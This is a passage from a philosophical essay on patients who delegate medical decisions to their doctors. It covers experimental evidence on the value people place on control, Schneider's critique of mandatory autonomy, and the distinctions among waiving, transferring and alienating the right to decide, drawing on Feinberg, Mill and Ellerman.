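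Each bet paid $20 for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Before participants knew they would be betting, they looked briefly at the questions and estimated the chance that they, or the partner, would answer each one correctly. People who bet on themselves may simply be overconfident, so the researchers used these estimates to work out what each bet cost a participant by her own judgment.

Suppose a participant gives herself a 50% chance of a correct answer. A bet on herself is then worth $10 on average, half of $20. Suppose also that she will give up as much as 90 cents in expected winnings to rely on herself:

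| Partner's chance, by her estimate | Expected value of betting on partner | Cost of betting on herself | Her bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $10.00 | $0.00 | Herself |
| 52% | $10.40 | $0.40 | Herself |
| 54% | $10.80 | $0.80 | Herself |
| 56% | $11.20 | $1.20 | Partner |

Her control premium is 90 cents. Attitudes to risk don't affect the calculation, because both bets have the same prize and even a cautious person should prefer the one more likely to win.

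If participants had cared only about money, they would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, given their stated beliefs. They did so 64.9% of the time, and gave up 8% to 15% of their expected earnings on average. In the 2012 working paper, Owens and colleagues estimated the average premium, the amount participants would give up to rely on themselves, at $0.62 to $1.19. The most common premium was zero, more than a quarter of participants had a positive one, and some gave up money to avoid relying on themselves.

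These people may not have been paying for the final say. A participant who bets on her partner still chooses the bet herself, but the result no longer depends on her own performance. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira and colleagues (2020) tried to separate self-reliance, independence from others and power over others as motives among subjects in France and Japan. Subjects in both countries valued control for its own sake, but self-reliance was the only significant motive. A man choosing between surgery and radiotherapy depends on someone else's skill whichever he picks, so the premium may be smaller for him.

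### Why people give up control and also pay for it

The small size of the premium resolves much of the apparent conflict. On average, participants in the working paper effectively accepted a chance of winning three to six percentage points lower in order to rely on themselves. Someone with that preference could still sensibly delegate to a doctor she expected to improve her chances by twenty points. The partner in the quiz had no comparable advantage, and nobody would blame a participant for losing a $20 bet. It is unclear how the premium changes when health is at stake.

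Steffel and Williams suggest another explanation for why their participants delegated while the students in the earlier experiments wanted to keep the choice. Botti and colleagues *assigned* people to choose or not to choose, so those without a choice may have resented being excluded, whereas giving up a choice voluntarily is itself a decision. This seems right, but Steffel and Williams didn't test it, and it doesn't explain why students who did have the choice were so unwilling to pass it to the doctors.

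There is only weak evidence that people delegate choices about their own lives because every option is bad. People delegated no more when choosing between unappealing ice creams than between appealing ones, but disliking a flavour is too different from losing a child for this result to tell us much about grave choices. Experiments on passing the buck suggest that bad options do more to encourage delegation when the harm falls on someone else.

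### Why the motive matters

When a patient tells a doctor "you choose," the doctor's grounds for agreeing depend on the patient's reason. If a man with prostate cancer thinks his urologist knows which treatment is best, then before agreeing to choose, she should tell him that her expertise covers only part of the decision. He may still want her to choose, but he will need another reason.

A patient can want his doctor to decide for him without thinking she is the better judge. He may know that the decision depends on his own preferences and still not want to spend years wondering whether he chose wrongly. His peace of mind is then a reason to do as he asks, but only if she really takes responsibility. If she chooses monitoring and later reminds him that he could have refused, she exposes him to the regret he wanted to avoid. If he is exhausted, she has a reason to help now and ask again later,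 provided the disease allows it, as early prostate cancer usually does and a severe flare of colitis may not.

Some patients may say "you choose" because they feel that people like them have no business choosing. None of the experiments above tested for this motive, although it might partly explain why cancer patients with little schooling more often prefer a passive role. Such a patient defers mainly because he is mistaken about his own standing, not because he thinks the doctor would choose better or wants her to spare him regret. He has the same right to decide as any other competent adult. If she simply goes along with him, she may confirm the mistake. She can still choose for him, but she has good reason to tell him first that the decision is his to make or hand over.

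## The case against making patients decide

People are normally free not to use a right. A patient with a right to a second opinion, for example, needn't get one. Some writers on medicine think the right to decide about one's own treatment is different, and that a competent patient ought to decide even if he would rather not. Schneider, in *After Autonomy* (2006), calls this view mandatory autonomy and defines it as the idea that patients are entitled to make their own decisions and also "have an ethical or social duty to do so." If that is right, a patient who tells his urologist to choose is neglecting a duty, and she shouldn't choose for him.

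### From a right to a duty

Patients' right to decide began as a defense against doctors. *Revisionism Misplaced* (Rothman, 1999), a critical review of Schneider's book, describes how American doctors before the 1960s decided alone, with no written record, whether an old man's pneumonia should go untreated. Lawyers and philosophers then began to judge such decisions and made the patient's autonomy the guiding principle. In 1972 an American court held in *Canterbury v. Spence* that it is for the patient, not the physician, to determine where his interests lie.

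Nothing in this history obliges the old man to decide. Whether he has a duty to do so depends on why the right to decide is valuable. If it is valuable because people make their lives their own by choosing, a patient who lets his doctor choose gets none of that value. Walker (2020), in *Value of choice*, points out that this account suggests doctors should refuse to choose for competent patients who ask them to, and should insist that the patients decide. Something similar follows if patients should choose because they are the best judges of their own interests, since the right then benefits them only when they use it.

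Schneider (1994), in *Bioethics with a Human Face*, mentions other possible grounds for a duty to decide. A patient may owe it to himself to look after his health, and perhaps he does that best by making his own medical decisions. He may also owe it to other people not to burden them with a grave choice. This last argument has some force when a daughter would have to choose for her father, but less when the choice would fall to a urologist, who makes hard decisions for a living and can refuse.

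### Who believes in the duty

Schneider concedes that the strongest form of mandatory autonomy has "relatively few avowed proponents," but he finds increasingly strong versions of it among bioethicists, doctors, patients and his own medical students.

Rothman suspects that this case is aimed at a straw man, because he knows of nobody who wants to compel patients to decide. The philosopher Dan Brock, whom Schneider quotes, described a "mandatory model" only to contrast it with the "optional" one he favors, in which patients may take an active part but don't have to. The closest example Rothman finds is Jay Katz, a physician at Yale Law School, who was so eager to get doctors and patients talking that he sometimes exaggerated the need for patients to decide. The bioethicist Robert Veatch may be another. Rothman thinks Veatch mainly wants better conversations, but The New Republic's *Autonomy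 Amuck* quotes Veatch describing a future in which doctors assist patients "who will have to take charge and heal themselves."

Milder versions are easier to find. In 1995 the American Medical Association's ethics council told patients they had a responsibility to learn as much as they could about their choice of health plans. Andy Grove, who ran Intel and had prostate cancer, wrote that people who look after their investments should look after their lives as well. Kehl and colleagues advise promoting shared decisions even with patients who prefer a smaller role. All of them would let the man delegate, but would nudge him toward taking part. Rothman seems right that few people hold the full doctrine, but Schneider's argument still matters because a doctor can press a reluctant patient to choose without holding any doctrine.

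### Schneider's argument

Schneider starts from the surveys, in which many patients say they don't want to make their own medical decisions. He denies that ignorance of medicine explains this. Jack Ende and his colleagues asked doctors how they would want decisions made if they themselves had a respiratory infection, high blood pressure or a heart attack. Even for these familiar illnesses, the doctors preferred to leave the main role to whoever was treating them, and became less willing to decide as the illness got worse.

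Schneider then argues that patients are badly placed to decide well. He gave many of his examples to the President's Council on Bioethics, an American advisory body, in *Aging and Care-Giving* (2004). In one study, researchers questioned women with breast cancer whose main concern was survival. Only 40% knew how much survival rates differed between their treatments, though the women had consulted an average of 5.5 sources of information. Schneider and a physician also explained the evidence on prostate cancer screening to individual men in Ann Arbor, spending up to an hour and a half with each. A man would then choose the test because he believed prevention was better than cure, although the test doesn't prevent cancer.

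Schneider also watched people with failing kidneys choose between two kinds of dialysis. Some rejected one kind as soon as they heard that it involved needles. Others chose the needles after hearing that the alternative meant a tube that would show in a bathing suit. They never asked which treatment had the higher death rate. Schneider admits that his account is a caricature but thinks it captures the truth.

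Even a careful patient has to predict how he will feel about living with the result, and people tend to overestimate how bad illness will be. A colostomy, for example, is an opening in the abdomen through which the bowel empties into a bag. On a scale from 0 (death) to 1 (perfect health), people without a colostomy rate life with one at 0.80, while people who have one rate it at 0.92. The man with prostate cancer may also be overestimating how much he would mind incontinence.

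But his urologist may overestimate it too. In a study of 126 elderly outpatients with chronic diseases, doctors rated their patients' quality of life significantly lower than the patients did. Schneider uses this finding to show how hard it is to imagine life with an illness, but it also shows that handing the decision to a doctor doesn't remove the error.

### The failure of informed consent

Informed consent policy is meant to equip patients to decide, but Schneider thinks decades of effort have shown that it can't. Clarence Braddock and his colleagues studied conversations between doctors and patients, looking for seven elements, including the alternatives, their pros and cons, the patient's preferences and whether the patient had understood. Only 9.0% of decisions met the criteria for completeness. The figure was 17.2% for basic decisions and 0.5% for complex ones, even though doctors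 generally discussed complex decisions more thoroughly. Presumably the discussion of a complex decision had to cover more of the elements to count as complete. Doctors checked the patient's understanding in no more than 6.9% of decisions at any level of complexity.

This is good evidence that doctors don't inform patients, but much weaker evidence that patients can't take the information in, because so few of them received it. David Herz and his colleagues tested comprehension more directly in 106 patients facing routine operations on the neck or lower back. A surgeon explained the operation and its alternatives with printed materials and anatomical models, and asked patients to repeat in their own words what they had learned. A nurse educator then covered the same topics with the patients and their families. Directly afterwards, the patients correctly answered 53.1% of multiple-choice questions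 and 34% of open-ended ones. On questions about the risks of surgery, they scored 50% and 22.8% respectively. Patients with graduate education did only slightly better on the open-ended questions overall, at 36.5%.

A low score on such a test doesn't prove that a patient chose badly, since someone can sensibly agree to an operation even if they forget the details of post-operative care. The patients also met the surgeon again, apparently after the test, and may have learned some of what they had missed. But they scored only 35% on the goals of the surgery and 26% on its benefits, and it's hard to decide whether to have an operation without understanding these.

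Schneider thinks such results are typical of laws that rely on disclosure. He lists eight conditions a disclosure has to meet, from someone actually providing the information to the recipient using it intelligently. If each condition independently held 90% of the time, all eight would hold only 43% of the time.

He concludes that bioethicists should stop asking what patients ought to want and find out what they do want. When he asks patients what they want from doctors, they usually mention competence and kindness. He therefore wants bioethicists to spend more effort on problems such as untreated pain, which half of the seriously ill hospital patients in a large American study reported.

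If patients are bad at deciding, that counts against letting eager patients decide as much as against making reluctant ones do it. Schneider doesn't want to abolish the right to decide, and his argument doesn't require him to. A duty to decide puts a heavy burden on people who don't want it, so its defenders have to show that it does enough good to justify the burden. Evidence that patients often choose badly makes this harder to show, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks choosing for oneself is valuable even when done badly.

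### Who would gain from a retreat

Rothman agrees with more of this than his tone suggests. He accepts that some patients may be happier leaving decisions to their doctors, and he defends autonomy as "optional rather than mandated." But he complains that Schneider has forgotten why patients needed rights. Doctors still know far more than their patients, and medical schools spend much less time teaching students how to give patients information than how to get it from them. When Rothman wrote, American doctors were seeing patients on ten-minute schedules and had growing financial conflicts of interest, and he could not think of "a worse time to champion the idea of passive patients." Schneider's book ends with ten rules for doctors, such as introducing themselves to strangers and returning phone calls. Rothman objects that these rules concern manners and leave the doctor's power unchanged.

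These are good reasons to protect the right to decide, but they don't oblige the man with prostate cancer to use it, and Rothman doesn't claim that they do.

Others blame patients' poor decisions on doctors' working conditions. Williams and Quill (2004), in *Physician Autonomy, Paternalism, and Professionalism*, argue that the rules of managed care and the pressure to see more patients have damaged patients' ability to make informed choices. This could explain much of Braddock's result but not Herz's, since those patients had plenty of time and attention. Schneider adds that the legal scholar Peter Schuck found similar problems in Canada, Europe and Japan, where health care is organized differently.

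Better support is the obvious remedy if patients are poorly informed. *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions* (Stacey, Lewis and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 209 trials of pamphlets, videos and websites that set out the options and help patients work out what matters most to them. In an editorial Cochrane published with the review, Ryan and Hill expressed confidence that such aids are effective. However, NZ Doctor reports that none of the trials measured whether patients ended up with the health outcomes they preferred. Decision aids partially answer Schneider's claim that nothing can equip patients to choose, but they don't help a man who understands his options and still doesn't want to pick one. He could, though, fill in the part about what matters to him and let his urologist use it to choose.

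Doctors may also misjudge which patients want to be spared a decision. Clinicians in Strull's survey overestimated how much their patients wanted to take part. 47% of patients wanted the clinician to decide without their participation, but clinicians thought this was true in only 22% of cases. A doctor who had read Schneider might underestimate it instead. Schneider recounts how Jerome Groopman, a physician who writes for *The New Yorker*, told a patient, Maxine, that "most people" would refuse machines like respirators once their brain was impaired and their quality of life could not improve. She said haltingly that she didn't think she would want that. When he pressed her, she whispered, "Yes, I think so," and he treated this as her directive. Schneider tells the story to discredit living wills, but it also shows how easily a doctor can take a frightened patient's reply as the answer he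 expected.

Using group averages to decide which patients get a choice would be no safer. Rothman asks whether doctors should have one standard of consent for a young, well-educated woman with breast cancer and another for an older woman with less schooling, who is more likely to want the surgeon to decide. Two standards would deny the choice to older women with less schooling who wanted to make it themselves. The doctor has to ask each patient whether she wants to decide, even when she probably doesn't.

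### The value of an offer one declines

Being asked to decide can matter to a patient even if he declines. In *The Significance of Choice*, his 1986 Tanner Lectures, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that having a choice can be valuable because it leads to better results, lets people express themselves, or conveys something about their standing. A diner usually gets a better meal by ordering for himself than by leaving it to the waiter. Parents want to name their own child even if a neighbor has a better ear for names. An adult may feel insulted if his family orders for him in a restaurant while everyone else at the table orders for themselves, even if he likes the food.

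Walker applies this to medicine. A patient who trusts his doctor's judgment and thinks she has his interests at heart should, as far as results go, prefer that she choose. He may also feel that picking one of two similar antibiotics expresses nothing about him. But if other patients get the choice and he doesn't, the doctor has treated him as less competent or less important than they are. She avoids this by giving him a real opportunity to choose, and if he then asks her to decide, she doesn't demean him by agreeing.

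Walker imagines a patient who discusses his treatment with his adult daughter, says he doesn't know what to do, and asks her to decide. She chooses no active treatment. The father may never have understood the risks well enough for his decision to count as autonomous by the usual standards. On Walker's account, that doesn't affect his standing, because he had the choice and did what he wanted with it. Walker offers this account as a supplement to others about why choice matters, so it can't by itself settle whether the father lost something by not choosing.

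The opportunity to choose has to be genuine. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, Scanlon imagines someone rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on a software update without reading the terms. Signing a consent form can be much like that. Walker thinks a doctor who offers a choice must also be prepared to accept what she considers an unwise refusal of treatment, even from a patient who ignored the information. He thinks this matters especially for people who struggle to be taken seriously, such as teenagers, migrants and older people whose memory is failing. But offering extra help with a decision only to these groups can be demeaning.

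So the urologist should offer the man the choice, and concern for his standing gives her no reason to insist that he make it. Insisting might even be a little insulting, since he has told her what he wants and she would be treating his answer as a mistake.

### Four kinds of doctor

What she should do after he declines depends on what a doctor is for. Emanuel and Emanuel (1992), in *Four Models of the Physician-Patient Relationship*, describe four ideals:

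| Model | The patient's values | The doctor's role | The patient's autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paternalistic | Objective, and shared with the doctor | Guardian | Assenting, now or later |
| Informative | Fixed and known to the patient | Technical expert | Control over treatment |
| Interpretive | Unclear or conflicting | Counselor | Self-understanding |
| Deliberative | Open to revision through discussion | Friend or teacher | Moral self-development |

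They illustrate the models with a 43-year-old woman, recently divorced and back at work, who has breast cancer that hasn't spread. The paternalistic doctor tells her that removing the lump and giving radiation is best, and has already asked the radiation therapist to see her. The informative doctor recites survival and recurrence rates and offers more facts if she wants them. The interpretive doctor suggests that she wants to fight the cancer but also needs time to rebuild her life, so radiation without chemotherapy seems to suit her, and then asks, "Do I understand you?" The deliberative doctor urges her to join a trial of chemotherapy, partly because it would help women who get the disease later.

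The informative doctor can't choose a treatment for the man with prostate cancer, as he asks. She can't even recommend one, for fear of imposing her will on him. The paternalistic doctor would gladly choose, but she would have done so even if he hadn't asked. She assumes that she already knows what is good for him, which she doesn't when the treatments differ mainly in their side effects.

Emanuel and Emanuel prefer the deliberative model, which demands the most of him. They hold that autonomy requires people to assess their values critically, decide whether those values are worth having, and act on them. Schneider quotes this passage as an example of how bioethicists overestimate people's appetite for reasoning. A deliberative doctor would try to persuade the man without coercing him, but he came for treatment and may not want to examine his values.

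"Shared decision making" is now the official aim of several national health services, but Lewis (2019), in *Getting Obligations Right*, finds that its supporters disagree about who makes the final decision. Some require the patient to make it, some want both parties to agree, and others leave it to the doctor. Only the last version would allow the man to discuss his fears with his urologist, let her choose, and still count as having shared the decision.

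The interpretive model comes closest to what he wants. The doctor finds out what he cares about and works out which treatment serves it best. But as Emanuel and Emanuel describe it, the patient still makes the final choice. They allow doctors to depart from their preferred model when circumstances justify it, as in an emergency, and a competent patient's request seems as good a justification as most. The urologist could then have the whole interpretive conversation and choose monitoring for him.

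Emanuel and Emanuel warn that an interpretive doctor short of time or skill may present her own values as the patient's, and that an overwhelmed patient may accept them too easily. The danger is greater if he has told her in advance that he will accept whatever she picks. She can reduce it by explaining how her choice of monitoring follows from what he told her, and asking whether she has understood him. He can answer that without choosing a treatment.

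## Waiving a right to decide and giving it up for good

Suppose the man with prostate cancer lets his urologist choose, she picks monitoring, and a week later he decides he would rather have surgery. He can tell her, and she will presumably arrange it. Now suppose he had signed a paper that gave her all his medical decisions for the rest of his life and allowed her to ignore his objections. In both cases he lets someone else decide, but the first seems harmless and the second alarming. Philosophers have worked out the difference mostly in debates about euthanasia and about whether a person can sell himself into slavery.

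### What a person can do with a right

The most useful distinctions come from Feinberg's *Voluntary Euthanasia and the Inalienable Right to Life* (1977), a lecture on whether someone who asks to die is giving up a right that nobody can give up. A person is at liberty to do something if he has no duty to refrain from it, but others may be equally at liberty to get in his way. A claim-right is a liberty that also gives others a duty, either to provide the thing or not to interfere with it.

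The right to decide about one's own treatment is a claim-right that puts at least two duties on a doctor. She must leave the choice among treatments to the patient, and she must not treat him if he refuses. A patient who says "you choose" plainly releases her from the first duty, but it is much less clear that he releases her from the second.

Some claim-rights are discretionary, so the holder may choose whether to do the thing. Someone with a discretionary right to go to Boston, for example, also has a right to stay at home. A mandatory right is one where the holder has a duty to do what he has a right to do. The philosopher Martin Golding gives the example of education, since a child has a right to go to school but no right to stay away.

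Mandatory autonomy, the view Schneider attacks, treats the right to decide as mandatory in this sense. If it were, a patient couldn't let a doctor choose even between two similar antibiotics. Feinberg thinks mandatory rights are reasonable enough for children but "offensively demeaning" for adults. He allows that adults have a few, such as jury service, which citizens may call a duty when they resent it and a right when they are excluded from it. But jurors serve other people, who need juries, and it's hard to see whom the man with prostate cancer would serve by choosing his own treatment.

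To forfeit a right is to lose it through some fault, as a negligent driver may lose his license. A patient doesn't forfeit his right to decide by refusing to listen to his doctor or by choosing badly. To alienate a right is to give it away voluntarily, so an inalienable right is one its holder can't give away. Feinberg points out that natural rights theorists tended to use a different word, "indefeasible", for a right the government can't remove, which is what many people take "inalienable" to mean. He adds that most of them thought governments could limit inalienable rights.

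"Giving away" a right can mean waiving it or relinquishing it. A landowner who invites a stranger onto his land waives his right to keep the stranger out. He releases the stranger from the duty to stay off, but he still has the right and can ask the stranger to leave. If he relinquishes the right, he no longer has it and can't get it back just by changing his mind.

Feinberg illustrates the difference with two ways of losing one's liberty. In the first, a man locks himself in a room and throws away the key, after arranging for people to bring him food every morning at nine. If he changes his mind at ten, he has to wait twenty-three hours for the next visit, but he can then end the arrangement because he has kept his right to liberty. In the second, a man contracts to become someone's slave for good, in return for, say, a million dollars paid in advance to a cause he favors. He can then come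 and go only as his master allows. If he changes his mind the next morning, he no longer has the right to leave.

Another example falls between these two. In an imaginary community, the men may go into a forest every spring with knives and bows, and those who do have permission to kill one another for one hour. Taking part is voluntary, but a player can't withdraw his consent once the hour starts. Feinberg says this is waiving only in a strong sense that amounts to short-term renunciation. In the more familiar sense, a person who waives a right can change his mind at any time, and saying "you choose" is normally a waiver of that sort.

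On the reading Feinberg attributes to the American founders, a person who waives a right is using his discretion, while alienating the right would mean abandoning that discretion. A right can therefore be both inalienable and waivable. Even if nobody can give away the right to make his own medical decisions, a patient can still ask his doctor to choose.

### Four ways of letting a doctor decide

The man with prostate cancer could ask his urologist what she would do in his place, and then do it. This would not release her from any of her duties, including her duty to leave the choice to him.

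If a patient tells someone "you choose this time," he releases that person from the duty to leave this one choice to him, but not from the duty to stop if he objects. If that person picks surgery, the patient can still refuse to go to the hospital.

A standing authorisation also covers choices that haven't come up yet. It suits monitoring, which goes on for years and keeps requiring small decisions, such as whether a rising test result calls for a biopsy. He might tell her to make them all and just let him know when to turn up. She then needn't consult him each time, but he can cancel the authorisation whenever he likes.

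In a binding transfer, he would also permanently release her from the duty to stop when he objects. If she chose surgery and he refused it, his refusal would not bind her. He could ask her to give the decisions back, as a slave can ask his master for freedom, but she could say no.

| Arrangement | Duty he releases her from | For how long | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking advice and following it | None | Not applicable | He can, by ignoring the advice |
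| "You choose this time" | Leaving this choice to him | Until this treatment is settled | He can, until the treatment takes place |
| Standing authorisation | Leaving him each choice in the agreed area | Until he cancels it | He can, at any time |
| Binding transfer | Leaving him the choices, and stopping when he objects | For good | Only she can |

The man's waiver releases the urologist from a duty, so she may choose for him, but it doesn't oblige her to, just as a landowner's invitation doesn't oblige a stranger to come in. If she agrees, she takes on a new duty to choose for his sake rather than, for instance, to fill a gap in the surgical schedule.

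Taking back her authority is different from undoing what she did with it. If she chooses surgery and he goes through with it, the loss of his prostate is permanent, but he could have cancelled the waiver at any time up to the operation. Feinberg accordingly counts a living will, in which a person refuses treatment in advance, as a revocable waiver, although it may result in death. This seems a little too simple, because a living will usually takes effect when the person who made it is unconscious or confused and can no longer revoke it.

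Some arrangements fall between the third and the fourth. Suppose the man chooses radiotherapy, expects to lose his nerve after a few sessions, and asks his urologist to make him finish the course whatever he says later. Like the players in the forest, he would renounce his right for a fixed time. One reason to let him do this is that he is trying to protect his considered decision from a weakness he can foresee. But to honor the agreement, she might need to have him held down on a table while he protests. The right to refuse treatment seems much harder to give up, even briefly, than the right to choose it.

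### Mill on being free not to be free

The debate about binding transfers is largely about slavery contracts, which have real legal precedents. Ellerman recounts in *Inalienable Rights* that Roman law allowed a free person over twenty to let himself be sold in order to share in the price. In the decade before the American Civil War, six states had laws under which free Black people could "voluntarily" become slaves. Any such consent must be suspect, given the conditions of the time. But someone who objects even to a fully voluntary slavery contract has to explain what is wrong with it apart from coercion.

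In *On Liberty*, John Stuart Mill opposed interfering with people for their own good but thought a contract to become a slave should be void. Sneddon (2001) quotes the passage at length in *What's Wrong with Selling Yourself into Slavery?*, and it contains two distinct reasons for voiding such a contract.

Mill gives two reasons against letting a man sell himself into slavery. First, he thinks we should leave people alone partly because a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. A slave's staying with his master is no such evidence, since he has to stay either way. Second, we let a man dispose of his own life out of regard for his liberty, but by selling himself he gives up all use of it beyond that single act. Mill concludes that the principle of freedom can't require that he be "free not to be free."

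The man with prostate cancer can cancel a standing authorisation with a phone call, so every month he leaves it in place gives his urologist a little more reason to think it suits him, though only a little, because people also leave things in place out of habit. After a binding transfer, her only evidence of this kind is that he once signed a paper, and that evidence gets older every year.

Mill's other reason is harder to limit. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, whom Sneddon discusses, drew from it the principle that paternalism is justified only to preserve a wider range of freedom for the person concerned. He thought this supported laws requiring seat belts and motorcycle helmets. But people often narrow their own options. A man who has his prostate removed can't later try monitoring. If any loss of future freedom made a choice void, few serious choices would be valid. If only a total loss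 does, Mill's reason rules out slavery but doesn't stop a man from making a binding transfer of decisions about his prostate, since he would still be free to marry, move house and vote as he pleased.

Neither reason counts against a delegation the man can revoke. He keeps his future freedom, and may have more of it if the urologist's choice keeps him well.

Sneddon thinks Mill and Dworkin focus on the wrong value. In his view, freedom matters because it allows people to rule themselves, and a self-ruling person can let a physician decide their treatment. But he objects to selling oneself into slavery. He argues that a person has the right to rule himself because he has certain mental capacities, which depend on his brain. Signing a slavery contract doesn't change his brain, so it can't change his moral status, because a moral fact can't change unless the facts it depends on change.

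This argument overlooks the contract he has signed. When a man sells his bicycle, he loses the right to ride it, even though his brain is the same as before. The argument works only if the right to rule oneself depends on mental capacities alone, so that consent can't affect it, and a defender of slavery contracts would deny that.

### Can responsible agency change hands?

Ellerman offers another explanation, which he traces to the Reformation and to the eighteenth-century philosopher Francis Hutcheson. A man who sells a shovel can hand it to the buyer, but he can't hand over his judgment or his responsibility for what he does. A slavery contract gives him the legal role of a thing, but his consent can't turn him into one. He can only keep deciding to obey. The law then counts his obedience as fulfilling the contract and treats him as a thing, although he is still a person. Ellerman concludes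 that the contract is void because it promises something impossible.

His best example is the hired criminal. If an employer and his servant commit a crime together, the law holds both responsible, and the servant can't plead that he was only a tool. Slaveholding states also treated slaves as responsible persons when they were accused of crimes. In *The Historical and Modern Arguments Against Contractual Slavery*, Ellerman quotes a pre-Civil War judge who openly said that slaves were persons with regard to crimes but things with regard to civil acts.

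A second example is closer to the patient's case. Under coverture, the old English law of marriage, a wife's legal existence was absorbed into her husband's, and she could own property or make contracts only in his name. Most modern democracies abolished this in the later nineteenth century. Ellerman imagines an updated version, open to either sex, in which a capable adult agrees to become the "dependent" of a guardian. The law may properly appoint guardians for children and people with dementia because they can't manage their own affairs, but the capable adult still can, even after signing the agreement. A patient who made a binding transfer of all his medical decisions would be in much the same position.

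Ellerman does not object to delegation. He recalls a medieval dispute over whether the Roman people had given their power to the emperor for good or only lent it to him. A delegate acts in the name of the people who appointed him, and they can dismiss him. A urologist with a standing authorisation is a delegate in this sense.

If the argument voids slavery contracts, it also voids ordinary employment contracts, because employees too go on making their own decisions, however short their contracts. Most people won't accept this consequence, but Ellerman welcomes it and would replace employment with firms that belong to the people who work in them. Anyone who sees nothing wrong in principle with having a job has reason to doubt the argument.

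The argument also has a gap. Even if agency can't be transferred, the urologist doesn't need the man's agency to make his medical decisions. She needs only the authority to choose his treatment, and people transfer that kind of authority every day. The argument does show something about responsibility, though. The man himself told her to choose and then turned up for the operation, so he can't avoid blame for choosing her to decide, even if he can avoid it for the choice of surgery.

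### Is autonomy a duty?

Robert Paul Wolff, a defender of anarchism, argues in *The Conflict Between Authority and Autonomy* (1970) that people have a duty to govern themselves. He reasons that because people can choose and can think about their choices, they have a continuing obligation to take responsibility for their actions. To do so, a person must work out for himself what he ought to do. He may take advice, but only after judging that it is good. Wolff holds that the primary obligation of man is "autonomy, the refusal to be ruled." A patient who lets his doctor choose even once seems to violate that obligation.

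Wolff thinks a person can give up his autonomy by no longer exercising his own judgment and simply obeying, though he always remains responsible for what he does. So at most Wolff shows that making a binding transfer would be wrong, not that the transfer would be void.

He also concedes that giving up autonomy is obviously reasonable in at least some situations. His example is committing himself to whatever his doctor prescribes. He even wonders whether, in a world of technical expertise, it is ever reasonable *not* to give up autonomy. It's hard to see how autonomy could be a primary obligation if people may so often reasonably neglect it.

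Another of Wolff's examples suggests how someone can follow another person's decisions and remain autonomous. A passenger on a sinking ship obeys the captain because he can see that disobedience would cause confusion. Wolff doesn't count this as giving up autonomy, since the passenger is acting on his own judgment. A patient who judges that his urologist will choose better than he would, or that he would torment himself if he chose, may be in much the same position. He seems to remain autonomous as long as he would stop following her decisions if that judgment changed. A binding transfer would require him to keep following them even then.

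It's also unclear to whom the man would owe a duty to be autonomous. If he owes it to himself, presumably he can release himself from it, as he could release anyone else who owed him something. Feinberg notes that many writers since Aristotle have found it paradoxical that a person could owe himself a duty he can't release himself from. If he owes it to other people, it should apply mainly where his decisions affect them. Wolff is chiefly concerned with moral decisions, and the choice between surgery and radiotherapy is hardly a moral decision.

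The philosopher Arthur Kuflik keeps the most plausible part of this view in *The Inalienability of Autonomy* (1984). Someone who promises to do whatever another person tells him has promised to do wrong if told to, and no promise can oblige him to do wrong, so he must remain ready to judge his orders. Kuflik doesn't object to deferring to people who know more, provided one is prepared to reconsider whether they deserve it. This is a good argument against slavery and blind obedience, but it's weaker against a binding transfer of medical decisions, because the urologist would mostly be deciding what happens to the man's own body and would seldom tell him to wrong anybody.

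### The case for letting people bind themselves

If a right belongs to a person, it may seem that he should be able to give it away. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick accepted this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Ellerman quotes him asking whether a free system would allow someone to sell himself into slavery and answering, "I believe that it would." Another libertarian, Walter Block, has written that the only problem with real slavery was that it was compulsory.

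Ellerman replies with a story about a man who envies the way his rich neighbor treats his dogs. The man agrees by contract to become one of them in return for several walks a day and meat for dinner. The neighbor soon tires of him and decides to have him put down. Everyone would call that murder, whatever the contract said. A defender of Nozick could answer that the man never agreed to die, but most people would probably still call it murder if the contract had allowed the killing. Nozick reportedly admitted in later life that some rights should be inalienable, though he never developed a theory of which ones or why.

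Feinberg's position also changed. In his 1977 lecture, he describes but does not endorse the view that a person can relinquish any right if the choice is fully voluntary. He adds that the state may never have good enough evidence that such a choice is fully voluntary, so it could always refuse to recognise one. The right would then be alienable in principle but not in practice.

Feinberg's later book *Harm to Self* (1986) goes further. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, the book defends an ideal of personal sovereignty on which a person may waive or transfer all or nearly all of his rights over his own life, even for the distant future. On this view, his present self has authority over his future self. Debts remain valid even when the people who took them on later think them unwise. By the same reasoning, a man of sixty-two could make a decision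 that binds him at seventy-five.

This is less permissive than it sounds, because Feinberg requires a choice to be more voluntary the greater and more irreversible the harm it risks. According to Arneson, a choice can fall short because of duress, a factual mistake, faulty reasoning, a lack of careful thought, or an emotional state that prevents clear thinking. A newly diagnosed cancer patient might easily meet the standard for letting someone else make one decision, but would have great difficulty meeting it for a lifelong transfer of the right to decide. In practice, Feinberg's liberal and Mill would void many of the same contracts, though Feinberg's liberal would have to respect a binding transfer by a calm, well-informed person who insisted on it.

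Arneson doesn't think even this person's right is absolute. Every right protects some interest, and an interference may damage that interest badly or hardly at all. Requiring people to wear seat belts limits their self-determination much less than dictating their religion does. When an interference limits a person's self-determination only slightly and saves him from something terrible, Arneson thinks it would be fanatical to rule it out.

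Applied to binding transfers, this is perhaps the most convincing argument. If nobody will enforce the man's transfer, he can still let his urologist decide everything for as long as he likes. He loses only the power to stop himself from changing his mind. That power has some value, as the radiotherapy example shows, but losing it seems minor compared with the danger of being stuck for life with a doctor who chooses badly.

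Arneson also complains that opposition to paternalism looks like an "ideology of the good choosers," because it benefits people who reason well and leaves people who reason badly to ruin themselves, often through no fault of their own. This complaint supports delegation, since a bad chooser can do better by having a good one choose for him. But he may also be bad at choosing whom to trust, so being able to end the arrangement matters more for him than for most people.

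A last objection is that a person is more like a trustee of his life than its owner, and so has a duty not to waste it. Arneson is thinking mainly of people who would throw their lives away for frivolous reasons. He admits that it is unclear how much this duty demands, and many people will doubt that it exists. Even if it does, a person can let someone competent decide for him without neglecting it, just as a trustee can hire a manager. He would neglect it only if he gave that person control of his whole life and kept no power to step in.

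### What a valid waiver needs

None of these arguments gives the man with prostate cancer a good reason not to let his urologist choose, so long as he can change his mind. But a doctor can't treat every "you choose" as a valid waiver. Courts apply their own tests, and a waiver also has to meet several moral conditions.

A person needs the capacity to hand over a decision. A standing authorisation requires more capacity than "you choose this time," because the person giving it has to appreciate that it will cover situations neither party can foresee, and that their own wishes may change.

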